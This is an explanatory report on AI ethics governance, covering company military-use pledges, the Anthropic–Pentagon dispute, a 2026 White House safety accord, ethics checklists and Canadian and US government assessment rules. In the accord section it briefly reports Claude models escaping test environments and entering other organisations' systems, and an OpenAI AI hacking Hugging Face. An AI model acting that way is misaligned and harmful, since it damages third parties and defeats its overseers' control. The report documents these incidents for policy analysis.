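On 4 February 2025 Google edited the web page that set out its principles, removing the list of applications it had pledged not to pursue. The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. The new principles still mentioned international law and human rights.

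OpenAI dropped its ban on military use more quietly. Until January 2024, its usage policies prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept, a news site, noticed that a new version no longer mentioned the military, though it still barred people from using OpenAI's models to develop weapons or harm others. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a cybersecurity project with a US defence research agency. By the end of the year it had agreed to work on anti-drone systems with Anduril, a weapons company, and in June 2025 it won a US defence department contract worth up to $200 million. How much business the old ban turned away isn't public, so its effect on deployment is unclear.

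Anthropic never promised to stay out of military work. In July 2025 it won a contract worth up to $200 million from the US Department of Defense, and the military used its Claude models on classified networks. Anthropic kept two restrictions, which barred the department from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

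In early 2026 the defence department insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Its officials said they had no plans for either of the forbidden uses, but that a supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces operate. They threatened to cancel the contract and to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might endanger national security. On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to drop the restrictions.

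The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the designation. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours. It said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, but it accepted the department's standard of lawful use. After criticism, it added more explicit wording on surveillance.

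The designation could cost Anthropic more than the lost contract because it could drive away customers that did business with the military. Company executives told a court that it might reduce 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

Anthropic sued in two courts in March and got different rulings. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case. After those rulings, the defence department could keep Anthropic out of its contracts, while other agencies could go on using Claude. Neither court had made a final decision on whether the designations were lawful. Despite the dispute, Amodei signed a White House agreement on AI safety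 that September.

One reason Anthropic kept its pledge when Google and OpenAI gave way is that the pledge was narrow. OpenAI's old policy excluded the military as a customer, so it meant forgoing more sales as military interest in AI grew. Anthropic could sell the department almost everything the department wanted and still keep its two exceptions.

The circumstances in which each company would have changed its policy also mattered. Google and OpenAI could revise theirs when they chose, while Anthropic would have had to give in to a public ultimatum, in front of staff and customers who had chosen the company partly for its reputation on safety.

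Employee pressure probably explains part of Google's change. Staff protests helped create the 2018 pledge, but Google had become much less tolerant of them by 2024, when it fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus.

Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was small beside its annualized sales of about $14 billion in February 2026. But the threatened designation put far more at risk, and a company that cared only about revenue might well have backed down. Anthropic's leaders seem to have meant what they said, so this pledge is a poor guide to what others would do.

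The comparison is also somewhat too favorable to Anthropic. Google kept its pledge for more than six years and may have lost a chance at a $10 billion contract as a result, whereas Anthropic's pledge had been under serious pressure for only a few months when the courts ruled. Anthropic's refusal certainly changed whose model the military used, because the department quickly found another supplier, but any effect on what the military does with AI depends on the other suppliers' contracts and how strictly those companies enforce them.

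### The White House accord of September 2026

The agreement that Amodei signed in September brought back the general statement of good practice. President Trump and six companies signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

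AI companies had already made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. The new accord mostly covers how a company should supervise itself. It has four layers, and in December the companies and a White House task force agreed on the first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | First deadlines |
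|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
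| Board committee | Have independent directors receive reports and make sure that the company fixes problems | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The clause about hacking followed a series of incidents in AI testing. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

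The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and the December deadlines didn't add one. Duball reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary and notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

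Each company writes its own minimum internal standards, so it can set them at the level it has already reached. None of the four layers makes a release depend on the auditor's verdict. If an auditor concluded that a company's controls don't work, the company could promise to fix them and release the model anyway.

The accord may still improve practice at companies that lack one of these layers. Anthropic probably has less to change under it than a company with no outside evaluator, because METR had already reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. The deadlines also help, because a journalist can ask each company in January whether it has hired an auditor.

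But an internal team will achieve little if managers ignore it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had disregarded staff warnings about the security of its models. According to Duball, the warnings came months before OpenAI's AI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Reactions repeated the earlier debate about ethics washing. A summary of Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions open. Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard centre on internet and society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks.

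The critics have a stronger case here than they had in Europe in 2019. Duball describes the pact as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. However, the text leaves open the possibility that the measures will later become law, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start". If Congress writes these four layers into a statute, defenders of voluntary principles will have a second good example.

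### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles that resemble the lists of the late 2010s much more closely. They came from a meeting that King Charles held with AI leaders in September at Dumfries House, a Scottish estate. The foundation then developed the text in confidential talks with the participants, according to *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026).

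Two of the ten principles are general statements that AI is an essential engine of human progress and that prudence at the frontier is common sense. Three others are that AI must serve people and the environment, that power over it should be accountable, and that humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest. Four more are that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, that society should share its benefits and burdens fairly, that it can and should create more fulfilling work, and that it can and should widen access to education. The remaining principle applies the whole list to both the physical and digital worlds.

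It isn't clear that anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse, citing the BBC, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. But the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions only people from these companies and Amazon who helped develop the text. Faisal (2026) reports in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that there is no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism. The foundation says it never meant to prescribe a system of regulation, and offers the principles as values and limits against which people can judge their choices.

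The ten headings would have been familiar in 2019. They cover four of the five principles that Jobin and colleagues found most common, leaving out privacy. The environment, which few earlier lists mentioned, is now near the top. Caution about the most advanced systems has also become respectable. At the launch, Hassabis warned against building an autonomous or conscious AI "that we risk ceding control to".

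The list sets a very low minimum, though, because a company can comply without testing a model, delaying a release or turning down a customer. It would be hard even to accuse a company of breaking a principle such as prudence, because the company can argue that whatever it did was prudent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who leads an association for safe AI, responded that companies can't carry on as if they get to decide what happens, according to *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026) in The New Statesman, a Ghanaian newspaper. He wants governments to act on the developers' own warnings.

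John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said engineers would have to put them into practice. That would mean deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring it as it changes, and being ready to step in when something goes wrong.

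## Ethics checklists inside companies and research conferences, from 2018

To apply a principle, engineers usually have to turn it into questions about a particular system. In 2018 Mike Loukides and two colleagues published a checklist for people who build data products, partly inspired by Gawande's writing on checklists in medicine. Many others followed, including Deon, a small program from the data science company DrivenData that generates an ethics checklist for a project. By March 2024 the OECD's online catalogue listed 703 tools for trustworthy AI, according to *The rise of checkbox AI ethics* (Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena, 2024). That count includes software, standards and training courses as well as checklists.

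The EU's list came from the same expert group that had dropped its red lines in 2019. The group presented the list, known as ALTAI, in July 2020 after a pilot with more than 350 participants, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). ALTAI has seven sections, one for each requirement in the group's guidelines. In the online version, a team describes its system, rates its own organisation and receives recommendations.

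ALTAI is a pure self-assessment. Only the user sees the results, according to the Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI*. Confidentiality probably makes people answer more honestly, but it also means no outsider learns of a bad result. A company can ignore all of ALTAI's recommendations and still release the system.

### What a team must do to tick a box

A single item on Microsoft Research's fairness checklist can involve a lot of work. Madaio, Stark and colleagues developed the checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies and grouped its items by project stage, from the first idea to maintenance after launch (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, 2020).

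The first item is to "scrutinize system vision for potential fairness-related harms to stakeholder groups". It lists types of harm, such as a system denying people an opportunity, working less well for them or stereotyping them. The team must also weigh the expected benefits against the harms for each group.

Suppose the team is building software that ranks job applicants. To complete this item properly, it would have to work out which groups the ranking could hurt, such as older people or those with foreign qualifications, how the software might push good candidates down the list, and whether faster hiring is worth that risk. This could easily take several meetings.

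A later item is to "solicit input and concerns" about the system's design, its data and its definition of fairness from members of affected groups, subject experts and other employees. For the hiring software, that might mean finding older job seekers, explaining the product to them and recording their objections. Most of the practitioners thought such consultation would be difficult because they lacked the resources or a good method. Even those who had consulted affected communities were unsure how to use the feedback when paying customers had more influence.

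Neither item sets a standard for passing. The checklist doesn't specify how many job seekers the team must consult or what should happen if they all object. A careful team that spent a month on these two items and a careless team that spent ten minutes could both tick the boxes.

Madaio and colleagues deliberately left out pass marks because they wanted the items to start discussions, and some participants had warned that teams would game a numerical target. But engineers often want a target. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), an ethics worker who recommended fairness software to engineers recalled them asking, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" The engineers had a point, because nobody can clearly fail an open question, but a team may improve a number without making the system fairer.

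### Why people ignore or misuse checklists

Madaio and colleagues conducted 14 interviews and then held 27 workshops. Participants marked which items on a draft checklist would be easy or hard for their teams, suggested changes, and reacted to short picture stories about teams using the checklist.

Most fairness work at the participants' companies happened by chance. An engineer might notice a problem and mention it to whoever sat nearby. One participant said that when a team is short of time, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes". Most participants liked the idea of a checklist because it could make fairness an official task.

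Practitioners also expected a checklist to fail if it didn't fit the way they already worked. Madaio and colleagues found a precedent in aviation, where manufacturers often wrote the checklists and airlines seldom adapted them. Pilots skipped items that seemed to repeat other checks, and such misuse contributed to several crashes in the 1980s. For AI teams, the researchers suggested placing checklist items at points where a project already pauses, such as a design review.

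Some participants worried that a checklist would make fairness look like a matter of compliance. One remembered colleagues who had ticked off every item on a software security list and wrongly assumed that their product was secure. Another said that product managers' incentives push them to look as if they have done the right thing. Teams also struggled with items that applied after launch. They already tracked a product's speed and revenue, but usually had no process for tracking its fairness.

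The study by Madaio and colleagues is useful for designing a checklist, but it doesn't show whether the checklist works, because participants commented on drafts and imagined how their teams would use them. The researchers recruited through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so the participants were probably more interested in fairness than most of their coworkers. The researchers planned to try the finished list with real teams later.

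### What the tools leave out

*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022) examined 27 AI ethics toolkits, including software, worksheets, cards and checklists. Technology companies helped produce 16 of them. Many toolkits described fairness as both a social and a technical problem, but most of the practical help was for data scientists working on their models. Many also told teams to consult the people a system would affect, without explaining how to find them or how much influence to give them. One toolkit recommended that community engagement be "power-aware" but offered no method for making it so.

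Wong and colleagues found the same gap inside companies. The toolkits were mostly designed as if the person using them could change the product. They would give little help to a data scientist who found a serious bias but whose manager wanted to launch anyway.

It is also unclear how well the tools work as intended. Kijewski and colleagues reviewed 17 earlier reviews of AI ethics tools, eight of them about healthcare. They found many tools for designing and developing a system but few for monitoring it in use. According to one of the healthcare reviews, fewer than a third of the tools it covered directly addressed how to judge whether someone had applied them successfully. Another found that none of the tools it covered explained how their makers had ensured validity or reliability.

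A hospital that asks its AI supplier for a completed ethics checklist may therefore have no good reason to think that completing it made the product safer. By contrast, large studies examined whether the surgical checklist reduced patient deaths, though their results disagreed.

In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) tested a checklist based on ALTAI as a teaching aid in eleven training sessions with a total of 432 people. Participants used the checklist to find ethical problems in fictional projects, such as an AI companion for families with children, then chose up to eight from a longer list of remedies.

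People tended to start with the problems closest to their own profession. Those with legal training started with privacy and discrimination, while many engineers started with technical reliability. A list that covers both could correct for this. *Adressing the Value of Checklists in AI Ethics Training* (Aucouturier and Grinbaum, 2025), an earlier defence of the approach, reported that trainees could usually pick out five to ten questions relevant to a project within an hour.

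These are encouraging signs that a checklist helps people notice problems, but the evidence is thin. Prégent and Grinbaum relied on informal observation and didn't measure what participants had learned. Only one session, with 15 people, was for working AI researchers and engineers. They also had no comparison group working without the list, whereas the earlier experiment on the ACM's code of ethics did.

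The exercises also steered people towards fixing a system rather than rejecting it. Participants could conclude that a project should be abandoned, but they had to explain why the available remedies weren't enough. That is reasonable in a practical ethics class, but in a company the same habit would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop a launch.

### Ethics staff without authority

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. The researchers had contacted more than 150, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice.

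The interviewees' colleagues tended to agree that ethics mattered and then say that they had to launch the product. They were rarely openly hostile. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when changes were expensive. One intern had to find evidence that his company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by acting on it, and he never saw evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams.

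Speaking up could be risky. One man started the AI ethics work at his company but left because he expected to discover a problem close to a launch and have to become a whistle-blower, and he saw no protections for whistle-blowers. Many interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who often felt the strongest duty to object. They mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines.

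Some companies had more formal procedures by 2023, when Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 AI ethics professionals at eight companies. Their paper, *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), describes release reviews in which product teams had to document a system's risks and get approval at several stages. At some companies these reviews began as optional and later became compulsory. Reviewers could require essential changes before release, while less urgent ones could wait.

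These reviews are real constraints, but they have had limits even at companies with well-developed rules. An applied scientist at one such company recalled being told that the team had three months before the launch of a major product, and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The scientist also described a dispute over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs that people might misuse. The product team considered them a selling point and kept them, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system.

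Since they usually couldn't give orders, the ethics staff looked for arguments that product teams already cared about. Legal arguments were the most effective. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of disagreement from executives. Ethics staff also presented ethical problems as product defects. For example, a manager said that racial bias in how a platform paid its creators threatened customers' trust. One interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product.

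Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the most basic version that a company can release. Problems that create neither a legal risk nor a worse product get little attention unless they cause a public crisis. One engineer wanted a platform to promote local community content, but the product team resisted because the category was too small to affect its main goals. A manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get work done if it significantly harmed the product and addressed no near-term legal risk.

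A few interviewees said legal compliance had taken over much of their teams' work, leaving too few resources for making systems easier to understand or giving users more control. In these cases, a legal minimum seems to have drawn effort away from voluntary work. But the technology industry was also cutting jobs at the time, and several of the interviewees were laid off. Without the legal duties, their employers might have cut the ethics teams further rather than let them do broader work.

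Neither study describes ethics staff stopping a product release, though there may have been cases that interviewees couldn't discuss. Both studies also relied mainly on ethics staff, and product managers might have described the same disputes differently. Still, if ethics reviews often stopped launches, we would expect at least a few of these 51 people to have mentioned it.

### Can a checklist help a junior employee speak up?

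Defenders of checklists can reasonably say that all this makes an official list more valuable. An employee who points out that the team hasn't completed an item takes less personal risk than one who says that the product is wrong. Several people in Madaio and colleagues' study compared a checklist to a "big red button" that anyone could press without becoming known as a troublemaker. One of them, who often raised concerns without such a list, felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel". Similarly, nurses in surgery felt more able to raise safety concerns after hospitals introduced checklists.

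The best evidence for this defence concerns software accessibility for disabled people. One participant said that once the company had a list of accessibility checks, it didn't matter if only one person asked for a review. Teams at first released products despite accessibility problems, but later "they definitely block shipping". This is a clear effect on deployment, but it comes from one person's account and does not concern AI ethics.

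Accessibility also has advantages that fairness lacks. Many accessibility checks, such as whether a blind person can use a menu with a screen reader, have fairly clear answers. Disability law in the US and elsewhere makes inaccessible software a legal risk, and Ahlawat and colleagues found that legal risk motivated product teams most.

The interviews with ethics staff are less encouraging. The man who feared having to become a whistle-blower already expected to find the problem, but he lacked protection and the seniority to make the decision. A checklist might have made his position worse by making him formally responsible for reporting bad news. At another company, the ethics team added a fairness measure to the software that engineers used to test product changes, but one team member said that "having people take action on it" was a separate matter.

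A checklist probably makes it easier to raise an issue. Whether raising the issue changes the product depends on who can delay the launch until it is resolved, and a junior employee rarely can.

### Does competition explain the weakness?

Competition gives companies a reason to overrule their ethics staff. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) argues that competition weakens ethical oversight even when a company keeps its principles, review teams and procedures. Frimpong calls this "ethics suppression" and finds it at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft.

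The idea is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for it. Frimpong used only public documents, such as company policies and news reports, and was the only person to classify them. Frimpong acknowledges that these sources can't show how the companies made decisions internally and that another researcher might read them differently.

The choice of companies is a bigger problem. Frimpong selected firms that faced strong competition and had already had public disputes over AI ethics or governance, so all four had both because of how they were chosen. To show that competition caused the disputes, the study would have needed companies under less pressure, or the same companies before and after the pressure increased.

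The timing also fits the theory poorly. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the two ethics researchers at the centre of the Google case, left in 2020 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 set off the race in generative AI. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still treated the company as an example of the risk. If both open conflict and its absence support the theory, it's hard to say what would count against it.

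The interviews are better evidence that competition matters. One practitioner told Madaio and colleagues, "Our competitors are on a weekly cadence", and said that a company that took three years over a product would die. That study came out in 2020, so the pressure isn't new. Some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed in 2023 thought their companies were rushing to add generative AI without a matching investment in ethics. They may well be right that the rush made things worse, but these studies didn't measure how often ethics staff got their way before and after it began.

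### The NeurIPS experiment

Organisers of research conferences can reject papers, while most company ethics teams have no comparable power. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, began requiring every paper to include a broader impact statement covering the ethical aspects of the work and its possible consequences for society, good and bad. Authors who foresaw no consequences, as with some theoretical work, could say so.

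The organisers said they wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its statement. Under a separate rule, they could reject papers on ethical grounds, for instance if the main purpose of the work was to cause injury.

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) analysed a sample of the statements and found that they varied in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. Authors discussed subjects such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and some suggested ways to reduce the harms. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that authors needed clearer guidance and better incentives. The incentives were poor because an author who described a serious danger in detail gained little and might have worried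 the reviewers.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Authors had to say whether they had discussed potential negative impacts on society and whether their paper followed the conference's ethics guidelines. Other questions covered limitations, data, code and the treatment of human participants, including their pay. Authors could answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and a "no" didn't automatically lead to rejection.

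The checklist is easier to verify, since a reviewer can look for the paragraph on harms or the figure for participants' pay. But it requires less thought about consequences, because a sentence or two on possible misuse may be enough for a "yes".

Both versions came late in the process. By the time authors fill in a conference form, they have usually finished the research, and many have already posted the paper online. A rejection can deprive them of a prestigious publication, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the method.

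## Government checklists that public agencies must complete, from 2019

Governments can order their own staff to complete a checklist before using an AI system. Canada's federal government did this in 2019, and the US government in 2024. Amsterdam followed almost every recommended step for a single welfare model. In Britain, a researcher outside the police tested police face recognition systems against a list of minimum standards.

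### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and covers systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, according to GCwiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to tools that help an official make a decision about someone or replace the official, but not to systems still in a test environment.

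Before using such a system, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026, describes a version with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigating it. The department answers them when it starts designing the system and again just before launch, then publishes the second set of results.

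| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, disadvantaged groups among the users | 10 | 22 |
| System | What the system can do, who built it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The decision that the system makes or supports | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, and how easily officials can reverse them | 20 | 52 |
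| Data | Personal information, security, bias and accuracy | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | | **65** | **169** |
| Consultation | Whom the department consulted and what it did with their concerns | 4 | 10 |
| Other safeguards | Data quality, audit trails, appeals and privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | | **41** | **77** |

The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off the raw score:

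current score = raw score, if mitigation is below 80%

current score = 0.85 × raw score, if mitigation is 80% or more

The current score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels. The duties below come from the directive's 2023 text and the Secretariat's later guide to peer review.

| Level | Score | Outside review | Human role | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None |
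| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | The department's most senior official |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Suppose a benefits system scores 98 of the 169 risk points, or 58%, which puts it at Level III. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the score falls to 83.3, or 49.3%, and the system drops to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, the department would get no reduction.

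The department gets the drop by reporting one set of safeguards, and the drop frees it from another set. The system may then decide without a person, the department's top official doesn't have to approve it, and staff no longer have to take a training course.

The rule sensibly gives departments a reason to adopt safeguards early, and the discount is fairly small. Safeguards cannot bring a system with a raw score of 60% or more below Level III. But the discount can move a system with a raw score as high as 88% from Level IV to Level III, where it no longer needs the ministers' approval.

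A department could consult nobody and still qualify for the discount, because it needs only 62 points and the other safeguards offer 67. Under the instructions, departments that don't know an answer should choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for safeguards, because an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but not for risks, because a team that never investigates a possible harm can get a lower risk score than a team that investigates and finds one.

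The directive sets no score above which a system is forbidden, though ministers can use their own judgement to refuse approval at Level IV. A department that breaks the directive faces whatever penalty the Treasury Board considers appropriate under Canada's financial administration law.

Outside review offers some protection against generous scoring. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to check the department's answers first, since some later duties depend on the level those answers produce. However, the department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. It can also reject their recommendations, though the guide asks it to consider publishing its reasons. This resembles Allegheny County's ethics review, except that a Canadian department must publish at least a summary of the findings before launch.

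Level I systems don't require even this step. One such system helps staff manage recalculations of employment insurance claims. It received a raw score of 30, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, so its department didn't need a peer review or a public notice. That may be reasonable for a tool that mostly sorts paperwork, but the department's own answers determined whether any outsider would check them.

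### How many assessments are missing?

In April 2024 the public register held only 18 assessments. Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University, had used news reports, parliamentary documents and freedom of information requests to find 303 automated tools, almost all in federal agencies. CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported both figures. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reported that the number had risen by August 2024 to 22 assessments of uneven quality, nearly half of them from the immigration department.

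Departments didn't necessarily have to assess all of the roughly 280 systems. A government spokesperson told The Canadian Press that many government uses of AI don't directly affect people or businesses. One example is software that spots marine mammals in aerial photographs. Redden's list also included pilot projects, and the directive doesn't cover systems from before April 2020.

Some early assessments were missing, including the defence department's, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. The department had tried AI in hiring, using one product to shortlist candidates and another to assess their personality and cognitive ability. The project ended in March 2021.

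In November 2025 the government published a much larger list, a register of 409 AI systems in 42 organisations. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, found that 86% of the systems were for internal use and 44% were still in development. About a fifth used personal information, and the entries for another quarter didn't specify the data used. The fields that the researchers describe include the vendor and the system's capabilities, but not whether the department had completed an assessment, so an outsider can't easily tell which systems needed one and didn't get it.

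It is also hard to know whether the assessment has stopped any projects. Departments publish the final results only for systems about to launch, so a project dropped after a bad early score would leave no public assessment. Redden's database includes a cancelled project that searched social media for warning signs of suicide, and the Public Health Agency said the reasons for ending it included cost and methodology.

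The people affected by a system may learn very little even from a completed assessment. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined the assessment of a system that sorts temporary visa applications by risk. Only nine of the assessment's 65 risk questions asked for a long answer. The researchers compared the assessment with Reddit discussions in which applicants swapped experiences and tried to work out how officials had reached their decisions. For many applicants, waiting was a serious harm because it disrupted their work and family plans, but the assessment hardly captured this.

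People who post about a visa on Reddit are probably more frustrated than the average applicant, and some of their complaints concern the immigration system as a whole. The department says its automated tools can't refuse an application or recommend refusal. Still, a tool that selects applications for closer review can affect how long people wait, and applicants who can't see how it sorted them have little chance of challenging it.

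### Two American memos

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued its first compulsory minimum practices for AI in March 2024, under President Biden. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) applied them to uses of AI that affected people's rights or safety. In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced that memo with M-25-21, which kept the phrase "minimum risk management practices" and applied it to "high-impact AI".

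The new memo merged the two old categories into one (JD Supra, *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*). The table compares the main conditions.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Test in realistic conditions and assess the impact | Test before deployment and assess the impact |
| Independent check | Evaluation by an office that did not build the system | Review by someone who did not build the system |
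| During use | Monitor the system, train staff and keep human oversight | Much the same, with safeguards to limit harm if the system fails |
| Discrimination | Separate duties to look for it and reduce it | Covered through civil rights in the impact assessment, with no separate duty to reduce it |
| People affected | Notice, consultation, appeals and often a way to opt out | Appeals and a way to give feedback |
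| First deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| If a use fails | Stop it, or get an extension or waiver | Stop it, or get a waiver |

The 2025 list is shorter, particularly on discrimination and people's right to avoid an automated decision. But most of the core requirements stayed in place under a new president who had promised to remove barriers to AI. Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, took this as a sign of broad support for the practices. They are also easy for a White House to keep, because the agencies do the work and many of the conditions let them decide how thorough to be.

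A lot depends on which uses an agency puts on the list. According to the National Law Review, M-25-21 treats a use as high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or similar interests. An agency can therefore argue that a system doesn't count because its staff rely mainly on other evidence. Canada's directive is broader because it includes systems that only assist with decisions.

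An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system if following it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operation", in the memo's words. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and disclose it publicly.

### What happened at the deadlines

Under the 2024 memo, agencies had to stop any use that didn't comply by 1 December (FedScoop, 2024). But by 16 December, agencies had reported 227 uses that affected rights or safety, and 206 of these, about nine in ten, had received an extension of up to a year, according to the *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*.

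The agencies had nevertheless completed impact assessments for more than 80% of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%, according to the CIO Council's *AI in Action*. A use complied only if every practice was in place, so one missing item could require an extension. The count was incomplete and had reached 351 by late January 2025, out of 2,133 AI uses in all, according to the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory*.

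Two reviews had already given reason to distrust the agencies' paperwork. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that 15 of the 20 agency AI inventories it examined were incomplete or inaccurate. In September 2024 agencies had to publish plans explaining how they would follow M-24-10. In *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, judged most of these plans poor.

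M-25-21 then gave agencies a new 365-day deadline, so even an agency with a full one-year extension gained another four months. When that deadline passed in April 2026, FedScoop, a news site about government technology, contacted 28 agencies. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes a mixture of compliance, cancellation, relabelling and silence.

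The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had the most to report, filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, including software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It took four others out of use, either retiring them or moving them back to an earlier stage. The State Department retired one high-impact pilot, although its spokesperson said it had decommissioned nothing. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that didn't meet the standards, but didn't say how many.

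The timing suggests that the compulsory list led agencies to withdraw these systems, and this is the best evidence of such an effect in either North American scheme. The effect is small, however. The four withdrawals at Veterans Affairs amount to about 4% of its 94 high-impact uses, and some of the withdrawn systems might have been failing anyway.

Other agencies instead removed the high-impact label from their systems. The Energy Department had applied it to two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory, then decided that they weren't high-impact, which exempted them from the practices. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes could well be correct, because an office assistant that drafts emails isn't obviously a threat to anyone's rights. But agencies make the first decision about the label themselves, and an agency short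 of time can also remove it from a system that should keep it.

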